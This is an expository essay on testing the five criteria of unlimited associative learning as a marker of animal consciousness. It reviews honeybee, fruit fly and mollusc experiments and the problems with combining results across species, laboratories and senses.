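# Testing for unlimited associative learning one criterion at a time

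## Unlimited associative learning and its five criteria

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is an open-ended form of learning that the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka have proposed as a sign that an animal is conscious. "Conscious" here means only that being the animal feels like something, and that it sees, smells or hurts from its own point of view. It does not require language or self-reflection. Ginsburg and Jablonka developed the idea over some two decades and presented it at length in a 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. The most explicit definition came a year later in a primer written with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020), which lists as criteria five features that separate UAL from simpler learning.

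All five criteria build on conditioning. Suppose a dog's owner keeps its food in a cupboard with a squeaky door. At first the squeak means nothing to the dog, whereas food makes it salivate without any training. After the squeak has come just before dinner on enough evenings, the dog salivates at the squeak. This is classical conditioning. The squeak is the conditioned stimulus, a signal whose meaning the dog has learned, and the food is the unconditioned stimulus, the reward (or, in other cases, the punishment) that the signal comes to predict. If the dog also finds that pawing at the cupboard gets it fed, and so paws more often, that is operant conditioning, in which an animal links its own action to an outcome.

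Learning what an action brings and learning what a stimulus predicts usually happen together. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) point out in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* that an animal that learns that pressing a lever brings food also learns to treat the lever as a sign of food. They add that learning depends on surprise. If a squeak already predicts a dog's dinner perfectly and the owner starts switching on a lamp along with it, the dog learns little about the lamp, because it already expects the food.

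Conditioning of this basic kind is a poor guide to consciousness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of the book, describes people who learned to fear pictures they never consciously saw, after experimenters had paired the pictures with electric shocks, and rats with severed spinal cords that learned to avoid shocks to their legs, although no information about the shocks could reach their brains. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore looked for a richer kind of learning. UAL is "unlimited" in the sense that an animal with it could form more associations than it would have time to form in any lifetime, even if its senses and way of life put some of them out of reach.

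### The five criteria and their tests

Each criterion has a standard type of experiment, and each experiment needs a control because an animal can nearly always produce the same behaviour through some simpler process.

The novelty criterion requires an animal to learn about a stimulus that triggers no reflex and that it has not already associated with any reward or punishment. Bronfman and colleagues give the example of blue flowers with yellow spots, which provoke no visible aversion in an untrained animal. The experimenter first shows the stimulus to check that the animal doesn't react, then pairs it with sugar or a shock, and shows it again. A reaction after training could also be due to sensitization, since an animal that has just had several shocks may flinch at anything. A second group therefore gets the same number of flowers and shocks, but at unrelated times. The experiment shows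 learning about the flower only if the paired group reacts more strongly than the second group. According to Bronfman and colleagues, the sea slug *Aplysia californica* fails this criterion because its training only changes the strength of links between stimuli that already set off reflexes.

Compound stimuli are harder to test. A compound is a pattern of several features that the animal learns as a whole. Birch and colleagues give the example of a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular odour. An animal that avoids such an object after one sting may have learned the pattern, or it may equally have learned to avoid only the buzzing. Bronfman and colleagues' definition excludes the second case by requiring the animal to respond to the combination but not to the separate features or to the same features in a different arrangement.

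The simplest test they describe uses two stimuli, A and B, such as a light and a smell. Each comes with something bad when presented alone, but the two together come with something good. An animal that learns to avoid A and B separately but approach the pair cannot be adding up the values of the parts. Each part must have a negative value, since the animal avoids it, so adding them would make the animal avoid the pair even more strongly. The animal must instead be treating "A with B" as an item with its own value.

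A and B alone need to be bad, not merely worthless. If each led to nothing, an animal that only adds values could pass by giving each half a unit and responding only when the total exceeded three quarters. Even when A and B alone are bad, such an animal could also pass by attaching a value to the cage, which is always present. With −3 for the cage and +2 each for A and B, either stimulus alone totals −1 and the pair totals +1, which is right in all three cases. This animal should show strong aversion whenever the cage holds neither stimulus, so its behaviour between trials would reveal the strategy. A version with four stimuli, in which AB and CD are good and AC and BD are bad, avoids the problem. Each stimulus occurs once in a good pair and once in a bad one, so the two good pairs together have the same total as the two bad pairs, whatever values the animal assigns, and it cannot separate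 good from bad by adding.

In second-order conditioning, a stimulus that the animal has already learned about takes the place of the reward. The experimenter first pairs a light with food until the animal responds to the light. In a second phase, a tone comes before the light, and no food follows. If the animal now responds to the tone, the tone must have got its value from the light, because it was never paired with food. A dog that jumps up at the scrape of its owner's chair might be doing something similar, but the scrape also comes before dinner, so the dog could have linked it to the food directly.

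Two control groups address the remaining alternative explanations. One gets the tone and light together but never had the light paired with food; the other learned that the light means food but gets the tone and the light at unrelated times. If the tone produces the response in either group, the animal is generalizing from light to tone or has become excitable. Every tone-light trial without food also teaches the animal that the light no longer predicts food, so the experimenter can run only a limited number of trials before the effect fades. The usual experiment shows two links, whereas Birch and colleagues have in mind long chains whose links are novel compound stimuli or actions.

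Trace conditioning puts an empty interval between the signal and the outcome. For example, a tone plays and stops, and after a few seconds of silence the animal receives a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, which is simpler, the tone lasts until the puff begins, so the animal never has to relate the puff to a tone that has already stopped. Unpaired tones and puffs again serve as a control for general excitability. Experimenters must also show that the gap was empty, which is easy with a tone but difficult with a smell. Birch and colleagues concede that in the studies of honeybees and fruit flies, it is hard to be sure the odour had gone before the outcome arrived. If the odour lingers, a trace experiment becomes a delay experiment without anyone noticing. The definition also doesn't specify how long the gap must be. Bronfman and colleagues mentioned a minute or more, but the 2020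 wording requires only a gap and no overlap.

The last criterion is revaluation, a quick change in learned behaviour when the value of a stimulus, action or outcome changes. Birch and colleagues refer to experiments on outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats the same pellets and the experimenter makes it ill. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, gives it no pellets, and checks whether it presses less from the start. Withholding the pellets is the important control, because a rat that received them could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant, which is ordinary learning. To press less without them, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A comparison group gets the pellets and the illness far apart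 in time, so illness alone cannot explain the drop in pressing.

Reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli swap roles, is a more common but weaker test. Given enough trials, an animal can unlearn one association and learn the other at the ordinary pace. Whether a reversal meets the criterion therefore depends on its speed, but the criterion doesn't specify how fast is fast enough.

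### From learning to consciousness

None of these tests measures experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka infer consciousness from learning using an argument they borrowed from research on the origin of life.

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti faced a similar difficulty. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they agree more on a list of capacities that are together sufficient for it, including metabolism, a boundary, growth and reproduction. Gánti looked for a single property that only a system with all of these capacities could produce, and settled on unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that vary in open-ended ways. A system with unlimited heredity is either alive or dependent on life, as a virus depends on its host. Birch and colleagues use the term "transition marker" for a property like this, whose presence shows that an evolutionary transition is complete.

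The first premise of the argument about consciousness is that eight capacities, called the hallmarks, are jointly sufficient for consciousness in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature. The second is that UAL requires all eight. It follows that an animal with UAL is conscious, which makes UAL the transition marker. The table lists the hallmarks and Birch and colleagues' reasons for thinking that UAL requires them.

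| Hallmark | Meaning | Why UAL would require it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Perception, memory and evaluation feed a shared pool of information and draw on it | The animal has to integrate several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives a blue box, not blueness and boxness | There are no compound stimuli without it |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | The animal has to pick the compound out from its background |
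| Intentionality | The system represents the world and its own body | Storing a link between stimuli means representing them |
| Integration over time | Information from different moments comes together | Chains of associations between actions extend over time |
| Evaluative system | Things count as good or bad for the animal | Reinforcement is impossible without it |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and has a body to act with | Learning about actions presupposes both |
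| Self-other registration | The animal separates the effects of its own movements from outside events | It would otherwise confuse what it did with what happened |

Birch and colleagues hoped that nearly everyone would accept the first step, because it says that the eight hallmarks together are enough for consciousness but does not require any one of them. Even someone who thinks all matter is conscious could accept that. Defenders of higher-order theories do not, because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state, and nothing in the table meets that requirement. Birch and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and reject those theories.

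Masciari and Carruthers raised a different worry in one of the nine published commentaries on the primer. Humans have all eight hallmarks in a rich form, and nobody knows how far these can be pared down before they stop being enough for consciousness. In their reply, *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) propose taking away abilities such as language, inner speech, planning and mind-reading, and claim that what is left still suffices. They can cite people who temporarily lost language and later reported having had experiences throughout, but they admit that the support is thinner for mind-reading. The claim that a pared-down set suffices is therefore a reasonable conjecture with some evidence behind it.

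The second step is looser than its diagram suggests. The primer claims that UAL "plausibly" needs "some basic form" of each hallmark, and some of the reasons in the table also apply to much simpler learning. For example, all conditioning needs an evaluative system. UAL differs mainly in needing binding, broadcast and integration over time, and the behavioural evidence for these comes from different criteria, such as compound learning for binding and trace conditioning for integration over time. Passing one of those tests is a reason to credit an animal with one or two hallmarks, but the argument requires all eight working together in the same animal.

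The link between UAL and consciousness can be tested in people, because they can report what they saw. If someone could learn in the full UAL manner about stimuli they never consciously noticed, UAL would not require consciousness. Birch found no convincing demonstration of this, but also no direct attempt, and judged the hypothesis "very tentative". Even if the hypothesis holds, UAL is only a positive marker, so an animal that lacks it may still be conscious.

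### How the list changed

The criteria themselves have moved about. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues gave three conditions: the stimulus or action is compound, it is novel, and once learned it can support second-order conditioning. Lecture slides by Jablonka (2018) repeat those three, and Birch found the same three in the 2019 book. Trace conditioning and revaluation joined the formal list in 2020. Birch and colleagues explain in a footnote that the book had already treated both as essential, only outside the list. The 2016 paper bears this out to a degree. Flexible values and the persistence of mental states over time both appear there, though as characteristics of consciousness and not as conditions on learning. (That list of characteristics had seven entries; it grew to eight when agency and embodiment separated from the sense of self.)

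Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, reduce the five criteria to four. They merge novelty and compound stimuli into one capacity, learning to discriminate among new patterns with many features, and keep the other three. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, also list four criteria and call them "jointly necessary" for attributing UAL to an animal.

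The merger is harmless, since the 2020 primer already allowed for stimuli that are both novel and compound. Two other changes matter more. Jablonka and Ginsburg replace the primer's requirement of quick revaluation with values that depend on conditions, so that the same thing is good in one environment, bad in another and neutral in a third. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets has not shown this. They also treat second-order conditioning as one example of building new learning on old, alongside generalization, categorization and transfer. On a literal reading, an animal could now meet this criterion without any second-order conditioning. An animal's score therefore depends partly on which year's list is used. Success with novel compounds and second-order conditioning meets all the 2016 criteria but leaves two of the five from 2020 untested.

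Every version of the list is meant to define a single capacity. In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues describe it as one activity, in which an animal learns chains of associations between novel, compound stimuli, across gaps in time, and can flexibly revise the values involved. Experimenters have rarely set animals that task. Honeybees can learn about novel compound visual patterns, and they can do second-order conditioning with odours, but when Birch reviewed the evidence in 2019, he knew of no one who had tested bees for second-order conditioning with novel compounds. If bees also passed the remaining tests, each in a separate experiment, it would be an open question whether the results showed one capacity or five.

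## Separate experiments in different laboratories and species

The honeybee, *Apis mellifera*, is one of the most intensively studied invertebrates, and experimenters have tested it on something close to each of the five UAL criteria. If separate experiments are insufficient to show UAL in honeybees, they are also insufficient for nearly every other invertebrate.

Most of the experiments use one of two procedures. In one, bees fly freely between their hive and a feeding site, and the experimenter offers sugar water at some colours or patterns and not at others. In the other, the experimenter cools a bee until it stops moving, fixes it in a small tube and blows odours at its antennae. A hungry bee sticks out its proboscis, the mouthpart it drinks with, when sugar water touches an antenna. After a few pairings of an odour with sugar, many bees stick it out in response to the odour alone. *Invertebrate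 learning and memory* (Giurfa and Sandoz, 2012) dates this procedure to 1961. The procedure lets the experimenter control timing to a fraction of a second and gain access to the bee's brain, but it leaves the bee only one response to make.

### The honeybee record

Birch's evidence that honeybees can learn compound visual patterns comes from *Nonelemental visual learning in honeybees* (Schubert, Giurfa and colleagues, 2002). Free-flying bees found sugar at a yellow checkerboard and at a violet one, but not at a checkerboard with both colours. The design is the same as in the test with a light and a smell, but with the good and bad outcomes swapped. The bees learned to tell the two-coloured pattern from the others, so they were not just adding up the values of the colours. It remains open whether bees do this when the task doesn't require it. In a meadow, a bee might still respond to a yellow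 and violet flower by adding up the values of its colours.

Harnessed bees can solve the same problem with odours, when each of two odours alone brings sugar but their mixture does not. They can also solve the stricter version with four odours. The results are less clear for combinations across the senses. When given an odour together with a coloured light, the bees treated the combination as a whole if the light was ultraviolet, but if it was blue or green, their responses fitted a simple sum of its parts.

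Reviewers credited honeybees with second-order conditioning well before 2007, because of experiments going back to 1961. Hussaini, Komischke and colleagues (2007), in *Forward and backward second-order Pavlovian conditioning in honeybees*, judged the earlier experiments inconclusive and ran three of their own with harnessed bees. They first gave the bees odour A with sugar and odour B without. Then they presented a new odour, C, followed by either A or B. When C came before A, 40% of the bees extended the proboscis, compared with 20% when it came before B.

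The second experiment compared C before A with A before C and again found 40% against 20%. This is a useful control because both arrangements contain the same two odours. If the bees had merely become excitable, or if C smelled similar to A, the order should not have mattered.

In a third experiment, Hussaini and colleagues paired C with A before teaching the bees that A meant sugar. When they then tested C, 25% of the bees responded if C had come before A in the pairing, and 15% if it had come after. Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning. Strictly speaking, it is not second-order conditioning, because the bees had not yet learned to associate A with sugar when it was paired with C. In all three experiments, A, B and C were each a single odour.

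Trace conditioning in bees is harder to interpret. Szyszka, Demmler and colleagues (2011), in *Mind the Gap*, gave harnessed bees half a second of odour, then four and a half seconds of nothing, then sugar. Another group also got sugar five seconds after the odour began, but their odour lasted six seconds, so it was still present when the sugar arrived. During training, the share of bees responding to the odour levelled off at about 33% among the 110 bees with the gap and about 72% among the 93 without it. Half an hour later, the figures were 39% and 70%. When Szyszka and colleagues varied the interval, the longest gap that bees could learn across in six trials was 5.5 seconds, although practice with a short gap later helped them with a longer one.

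The difficulty, as Birch and colleagues conceded, is that an odour can linger after its puff ends. Molecules cling to tubing, to the walls of the apparatus and perhaps to the bee, and come off later. Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013), in *Trace conditioning in insects*, call many odours "sticky" and warn that trace experiments need controls for the residue. The lower success rate with a gap does not show that the gap was free of odour, because a fading smell would weaken learning, as would a fading memory.

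To keep odour from lingering after each pulse, Szyszka and colleagues sucked air away behind the bee, and they used a detector to check that each pulse began and ended sharply. The detector check used 2-heptanone, but the bees in the main comparison learned about nonanol, which evaporates less readily and is therefore more likely to linger. In a more direct check, they used a dye that reveals activity in nerve cells and found that the first response in the bee's smell centre stopped within about 0.7 seconds of the end of a half-second puff. Some activity specific to the odour continued after that, but unlike the first response, it did not predict which odours the bees would treat as similar. Leftover odour should have produced something more like a faint copy of the first response.

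Another of their results counts more strongly against the residue explanation. Bees learned from a single pairing when half a second of odour came before a gap of 4.5 seconds, but not when six seconds of odour came before the same gap. A puff twelve times as long should leave more residue, so bees that relied on residue should have done better with it. The honeybee therefore probably passes the trace criterion as Birch and colleagues worded it in 2020, though only for gaps of a few seconds, far short of the minute or more that Bronfman and colleagues mentioned in 2016.

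Experiments with colours avoid the residue problem because a light leaves nothing behind when it goes off. Dylla and colleagues describe studies, the earliest from the 1930s, in which free-flying bees saw a colour while approaching a feeder but not while drinking. The bees later preferred that colour. The experimenter has less control over the gap between colour and reward, since its length depends on how the bee flies, but the result suggests that bees can learn across such a gap with colours as well as smells.

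A forager from an outdoor hive has visited many flowers, and nobody knows which scents it has already linked with nectar, so even novelty, which seems the easiest criterion to meet, is hard to confirm. Szyszka and colleagues could measure how often bees extended the proboscis at an odour on the first trial, before they received any sugar, and compare later responses with that. This accounts for odours that already trigger the reflex, but it cannot exclude every past association, particularly a weak one. Birch and colleagues count the coloured patterns as novel, which is reasonable for a checkerboard but less so for yellow or violet alone.

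The evidence on revaluation is the weakest. In *Successive Olfactory Reversal Learning in Honeybees*, Komischke, Giurfa and colleagues (2002) studied harnessed bees that had learned to respond to a rewarded odour and ignore an unrewarded one. Bees can learn to reverse that choice when the odours swap roles, and the researchers trained them on a succession of such tasks. However, reversal is the weaker kind of test, and none of these tasks changed the value of the sugar. Birch and colleagues' summary of the bee and fly evidence covers compound, second-order and trace learning but not revaluation, though elsewhere in the primer they cite a honeybee reversal experiment as a sign of flexible values.

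| Criterion | Study | Sense | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Schubert and colleagues | Vision | Free-flying bees; yellow and violet each rewarded, both together unrewarded | Bees told the combination from its parts |
| Novel stimuli | Szyszka and colleagues | Smell | Harnessed bees; response measured before the first sugar and again after training | Responses rose with training; earlier experience of similar scents unknown |
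| Second-order conditioning | Hussaini and colleagues | Smell | Harnessed bees; A with sugar, then C before A | 40% of bees responded, against 20% when C came before an unrewarded odour |
| Trace conditioning | Szyszka and colleagues | Smell | Harnessed bees; half a second of odour, 4.5 seconds of nothing, then sugar | 39% of 110 bees responded half an hour later, against 70% of 93 bees without a gap |
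| Revaluation | Komischke and colleagues | Smell | Harnessed bees; rewarded and unrewarded odours swapped roles | Bees learned to reverse their choice; no devaluation of the sugar |

The UAL argument is about what an individual animal can do, but none of these results comes from following the same bee from one test to another. About 40% of the bees responded in the second-order experiment, and 39% of a different group responded in the trace experiment. If both rates held in a single hive, there might be no bee that could do both, because the two groups together would make up only 79% of the hive. That is an extreme reading, since a bee that fails to extend its proboscis once may be tired or well fed rather than unable to learn.

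Fruit flies have a similar record. Birch and colleagues cite experiments on compound visual patterns, including work with a flight simulator, and others on second-order and trace conditioning with odours. The odour experiments usually pair a smell with electric shocks. The experimenter then puts a group of flies at a junction between two odours and counts how many avoid the one paired with the shock. According to Dylla and colleagues, flies have learned across an empty gap of 15 seconds, nearly three times the honeybee's limit. But a group score is even weaker evidence about what an individual can do. If 60% of the flies avoid the odour on each of two tests, they may not be the same flies both times.

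### Birch's objection

In his 2019 review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, Birch objected that they had inferred the whole of UAL from evidence for its components. The book attributes UAL to all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopods. Birch thought this exaggerated the strength of the evidence, since nobody had tested any non-human animal directly for UAL. His main example was the honeybee. Nobody had used the kind of stimulus in Schubert and colleagues' experiment to test bees for the kind of learning in Hussaini and colleagues' experiment. Birch accepted that the separate results made UAL in bees more likely, but he considered it premature to conclude that bees probably had it.

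Birch argued against treating most of the components as nearly equivalent to the whole, because people seem able to manage some of them without consciousness. People learned to fear pictures that they did not consciously see, including pictures of wallabies, which are novel stimuli with many features. In another experiment he cites, people appeared to link a spoken name with a picture of a profession although they were aware of neither. If compound learning can happen without awareness in people, a bee's success with a checkerboard gives little reason to think that the bee is conscious. It would count as evidence only as part of a set of abilities that together require consciousness.

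Birch may have conceded too much here. A picture of a wallaby is a compound stimulus, but the people in the experiment could have learned to fear just one part of it, such as an ear or a patch of brown. Ruling that out would require something like Schubert and colleagues' design. By that standard, the bees passed a harder test than the people did. Birch's wider point still holds, because he could also cite experiments in which people used cues they did not consciously see to learn which actions were rewarded.

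Birch, the framework's most explicit critic on this point, co-wrote its most explicit statement, the primer, a year later. The primer accepts the objection and extends it to animals whose learning abilities hardly anyone questions. Experimenters had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and compound discrimination in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish. But as far as Birch and colleagues knew, these abilities "were always studied separately", so no one had tested, for example, whether rats could do second-order conditioning with compound stimuli across a gap in time.

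They nevertheless find it "very plausible" that rats and pigeons have the whole package, and they think one can "credibly conjecture" the same of honeybees and fruit flies. The learning experiments have the same form in both cases, but for rats there is also other evidence of consciousness, which Birch had described in his review. A rat has a cortex much like a human's, and the brain mechanisms that support consciousness in people probably have close counterparts in other mammals. Someone who doubted the learning evidence could still think that rats are conscious. Bees have no cortex, so the case for their consciousness depends far more on the learning evidence, and the missing test matters more.

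The primer is also not entirely consistent about what evidence would fill the gap. Its survey of species treats separate successes as grounds for a conjecture and says that hard evidence is lacking. In a later passage on testing the framework, Birch and colleagues say that an animal's success in various tasks, each testing a different element, would allow researchers to "positively ascertain" UAL. Read literally, that would let a honeybee qualify by passing five unconnected tests. Birch was right to require more in his review, because UAL is supposed to be a capacity to chain associations between novel compounds, and an animal could pass all five tests without being able to form such a chain.

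### Gaps between species

The honeybee experiments concern one species, but a table in Bronfman and colleagues' 2016 paper covers much broader groups. It lists molluscs, arthropods and vertebrates as showing UAL or "learned behaviors that can be seen as proxies" for it. Molluscs and arthropods are whole phyla, the largest divisions of the animal kingdom, and vertebrates make up most of another phylum. The arthropod row includes honeybees, bumblebees, fruit flies, cockroaches and shore crabs. The mollusc row includes both cephalopods (octopuses and cuttlefish) and gastropods (snails and slugs). The table shows which abilities researchers have reported somewhere in the phylum, but not whether the same animal had more than one of them.

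The following invented results show what can go wrong. Suppose experimenters have tested three arthropod species on every criterion, and the tests were flawless.

| | Compound stimuli | Novel stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Trace conditioning | Revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Beetle | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Moth | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
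| **All three pooled** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

The pooled row has a pass in every column, but each of the three species fails at least two tests. Each column needs only one success, so adding species makes a complete pooled row easier to get. This gives the largest phyla an advantage unrelated to how well any of their members learn. The real table also has no place for failures. A table that lists only successes would look the same if the crab had failed the second-order test.

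Molluscs closely resemble the invented case. Bronfman and colleagues thought that two kinds of land snail might have UAL, partly because the snails show second-order conditioning. In the 2020 primer, Birch and colleagues mention that pond snails can do second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but say they know of no pattern-matching experiments that tested snails on compound stimuli. They conjecture that gastropods lack UAL while octopuses have it. Pooling results across molluscs could therefore credit the group with second-order conditioning because of snails and with compound learning because of octopuses.

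Bronfman and colleagues are more careful in their conclusions than in their table. They call the evidence "patchy", attribute the relevant brain structures only to "some" molluscs and say that the sea slug *Aplysia* lacks UAL. But *Aplysia* is a gastropod, so the table's mollusc row includes relatives of an animal that they use elsewhere as an example of limited learning.

The real table also leaves second-order conditioning out of all three rows, although it was one of the paper's three conditions for UAL. The arthropod and vertebrate rows instead include navigation, learning about number and learning about concepts as proxies for UAL. An animal might do these things without using the abilities that define UAL. Some ants get home by tracking the directions and distances they have walked, which they can do without associating any landmark with reward. An insect that learns to pick the card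 with more dots may be responding to the amount of ink rather than the number of dots. Birch wrote in his review that it was unclear how these proxies related to UAL. Even convincing evidence of counting would not show whether the animal could learn across a gap or do second-order conditioning.

Combining results from closely related species is sometimes reasonable. Two species of honeybee have similar brains and lives, so a result from one is some guide to the other. Results from a shore crab are a much weaker guide to a honeybee, and results from a snail are a weaker guide to an octopus than one might expect given that both are molluscs. Even for a well-studied phylum, the results need to be sorted by species before anyone can say which animals have several of the abilities.

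### Gaps between laboratories and procedures

Even experiments on the same species can differ in method. Schubert and colleagues' bees chose which pattern to land on, and they could fly around it and look again. Hussaini and colleagues harnessed their bees in tubes and delivered odours to them. A free-flying bee learns partly from the results of its own actions, whereas a harnessed bee only has to learn that one thing follows another. Perhaps a bee needs to move around a pattern to learn it as a whole. In that case, the checkerboard result would not show that a harnessed bee could use such a pattern in a second-order experiment.

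The procedures also select different bees. Szyszka and colleagues used only bees that extended the proboscis when sugar touched an antenna, whereas an experiment with free-flying bees depends on those that keep returning to the feeder. Another difference is that Szyszka and colleagues took their winter bees from hives kept indoors. These differences weaken the assumption that the results describe the same typical bee, though they don't make any single result wrong.

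Differences in procedure can also look like differences between species. Flies learned across a gap of 15 seconds and honeybees across one of 5.5 seconds, but this could be due to the procedures rather than a longer memory for smells in flies. The flies received ten seconds of odour, delivered by hand, and learned to avoid shocks, while the bees received half a second, delivered by a machine, and learned about sugar. In flies, the memory seems to start when the odour ends, and in bees when it begins. Dylla and colleagues think this could reflect how the two insects live, since a fast-flying bee keeps running into new odours, but say the length of the odour or the method of delivery could also explain it. Deciding between these explanations would require testing both species with the same procedure.

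The separation between laboratories is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Harald Lachnit was an author of the checkerboard, second-order and reversal studies, and Bernhard Komischke was an author of the last two. In the honeybee table, only the trace experiment shares no author with the others. The people who could have combined compound and second-order learning were already working together, but their experiments were designed for other purposes. Hussaini and colleagues wanted to know whether bees were capable of second-order conditioning, and single odours were the sensible place to start.

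Some differences between procedures can also be removed. Niggebrügge, Leboulle and colleagues (2009) noted that free-moving bees learn colours quickly and showed that harnessed bees can also learn them in a few trials, as measured by proboscis extension. With a method like theirs, an experimenter can test colours and odours on the same kind of bee in the same apparatus. However, learning a single colour is a much simpler task than the two-coloured checkerboard, so harnessed bees might not pass Schubert and colleagues' test.

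### Gaps between senses

Even with one species and one apparatus, an animal might learn differently through different senses. Birch and colleagues acknowledge in the primer that learning to tell visual patterns apart and learning to tell odours apart may rely on distinct mechanisms, neither of which amounts to UAL. A hypothetical bee might have one learning system for sight, which can store patterns as wholes but cannot build new associations on old ones, and another for smell, which can do second-order conditioning but only with single odours. This bee would learn the checkerboards and learn that C predicts A, passing both tests as real bees do, but it could not do second-order conditioning with a compound stimulus, whether visual or olfactory.

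Other findings make this particular bee unlikely. Harnessed bees can learn odour mixtures as wholes, and the experiments with colours that vanished before feeding suggest that bees' visual learning isn't limited to things still in view. The two senses therefore seem to share more abilities than the two results in Birch's example suggest. But the findings don't rule out a smaller version of the problem, in which a bee has separate mechanisms within smell for odour mixtures and for second-order conditioning, and can't feed the output of one into the other.

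A more recent experiment with bumblebees comes somewhat closer to testing two of the criteria together in vision. In *How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers* (2025), bees saw one pattern on the way to a feeder and conflicting information on the way out. The conflict had little effect on the speed or specificity of their learning. The patterns were probably out of sight while the bees drank, so the bees would have had to connect the sugar with something they no longer saw, as in trace conditioning. The experiment had no second-order stage, so it does not resolve Birch's question, and applying its results to honeybees would mean assuming that they learn as bumblebees do.

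For honeybees, the most direct test would now use smell. Harnessed bees have learned odour mixtures as wholes, learned about a new odour from one that already meant sugar, and learned across a gap of several seconds, all in experiments that measured proboscis extension. An experimenter could replace Hussaini and colleagues' odour C with a mixture whose separate odours predict nothing useful, and replace A with another such mixture. Bees that learned to respond to the new mixture, but not to its parts, would have done what Birch said nobody had looked for. To test all these abilities together, the experiment would also have to require bees to do this across a time gap and adjust when the value of the sugar changed.

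## Theoretical arguments that the criteria form one capacity

Until experimenters run tests like that, the case for treating the five criteria as one capacity rests mainly on theory. In the 2020 primer, Birch and colleagues argue that the criteria form a "natural cluster", abilities that tend to occur together because their mechanisms overlap. If they are right, an animal that passes some of the tests is more likely to pass the others, so separate successes are some evidence that it has the whole capacity.

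*How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) summarizes the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of clusters, in which properties keep occurring together either because having some favours having the others or because one underlying mechanism maintains them all. A hawk's sharp eyes and strong talons are an example of the first case. Each would be much less useful without the other, which helps to explain why hawks have both, but a hawk with a broken talon sees as well as before. Speaking and singing are an example of the second case, because both depend on the vocal cords and laryngitis spoils both. If the five criteria are related only as eyes and talons are, an animal could have all five abilities and still be unable to use them together.

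### The links between the criteria

The closest connection is between novelty and compound stimuli, which Birch and colleagues treat as a single ability to tell new patterns apart. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make over a million possible patterns, so an animal that can learn any of them must be able to learn patterns it has never encountered. The reverse doesn't hold, since an animal might learn about a new odour without being able to learn a mixture as a whole.

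Birch and colleagues connect this ability to second-order conditioning through pattern completion, which means recognizing a whole from one of its parts. Suppose a bird that once escaped from a cat sees an ear above the grass and recalls the whole animal. If it then learns that a rustle comes before the ear, the rustle becomes alarming through its link to the ear, which is alarming because of the cat. Similarly, the tone in a second-order experiment gets its value from the light.

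Learning that a cat's ear goes with the rest of the cat resembles second-order conditioning only in form. The ear and the rest of the cat are present at the same time, and a bird could learn that they go together even if cats were harmless. Its brain would only have to strengthen the connections between cells that are active at the same moment. In second-order conditioning, the animal has to learn that one event follows another and pass a value back from the later event to the earlier one, so a brain could do either kind of learning without the other.

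Pattern completion is also in some tension with the standard test of compound learning. In that test, A and B are each bad alone but good together. An animal that completed every partial pattern would treat A as if B were there too, approach it and fail. Birch and colleagues recognize that completion has drawbacks, and give the example of an animal that flees from a faint vibration that sometimes comes from a predator and sometimes from a harmless passer-by. An animal in the wild has to fill in the missing part when it is hidden but not when it is absent. Passing the compound test shows that an animal can refrain from filling in the missing part, which is no evidence that it can complete patterns.

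The link to trace conditioning depends on working memory, the short-term store that holds information while an animal uses it. Birch and colleagues argue that an animal can tell two patterns apart only if it keeps one in working memory while it examines the other. In trace conditioning, too, the animal has to retain information about a stimulus after it has ended. This comes closest to an argument for a shared mechanism, because working memory is a specific component that both abilities might use.

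Whether animals use working memory depends on the task. In a matching task, an animal sees a pattern, then has to hold it in memory after it disappears in order to pick the same one from two options. The honeybees in the checkerboard experiment faced an easier problem, because they could compare the pattern in front of them with what they had learned on earlier visits, which takes long-term memory. Trace conditioning might not need working memory either, at least when the gap is short. An odour could leave a chemical change in the cells it excites, and sugar that arrives before the change fades could still strengthen a connection. A bee with only this kind of trace could learn across a gap of five seconds, but the trace wouldn't help it compare two patterns.

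Birch and colleagues link revaluation to the other four abilities by appealing to changing environments. A predator can suddenly move into a good feeding place, and an animal that couldn't revise its values would keep going back, so the other four abilities would be of little use to it. This explains why evolution might favour quick revaluation in animals that have the other abilities, but a separate mechanism could provide it. The argument also applies to animals with much simpler learning, since one that can learn only about single odours would benefit just as much from avoiding a place where a predator has moved in.

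In their primer, Birch and colleagues concede that the criteria "do not *logically* imply each other", but say that they depend on each other in realistic ecological settings. That is mostly a claim about which combinations of abilities help animals to survive, and it is compatible with five separate mechanisms. At this point they say only that the abilities are not completely separate. Abilities that overlap can still differ in strength, as a dog uses its legs both to walk and to swim but might walk well and swim badly. Later, they claim that overlapping mechanisms make the abilities possible, and derive predictions about development, species differences and brain damage. The ecological argument is a reason to test those predictions, but it cannot replace the results of the tests.

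Halina, Harrison and Klein, in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*, object that the framework avoids commitments about the mechanisms of consciousness, and therefore cannot distinguish "clusters" from "clutters" of properties sufficient for consciousness. The same difficulty affects the learning criteria. If experimenters only checked whether each ability was present, five abilities that evolution has brought together because they are useful would look much like five products of one mechanism.

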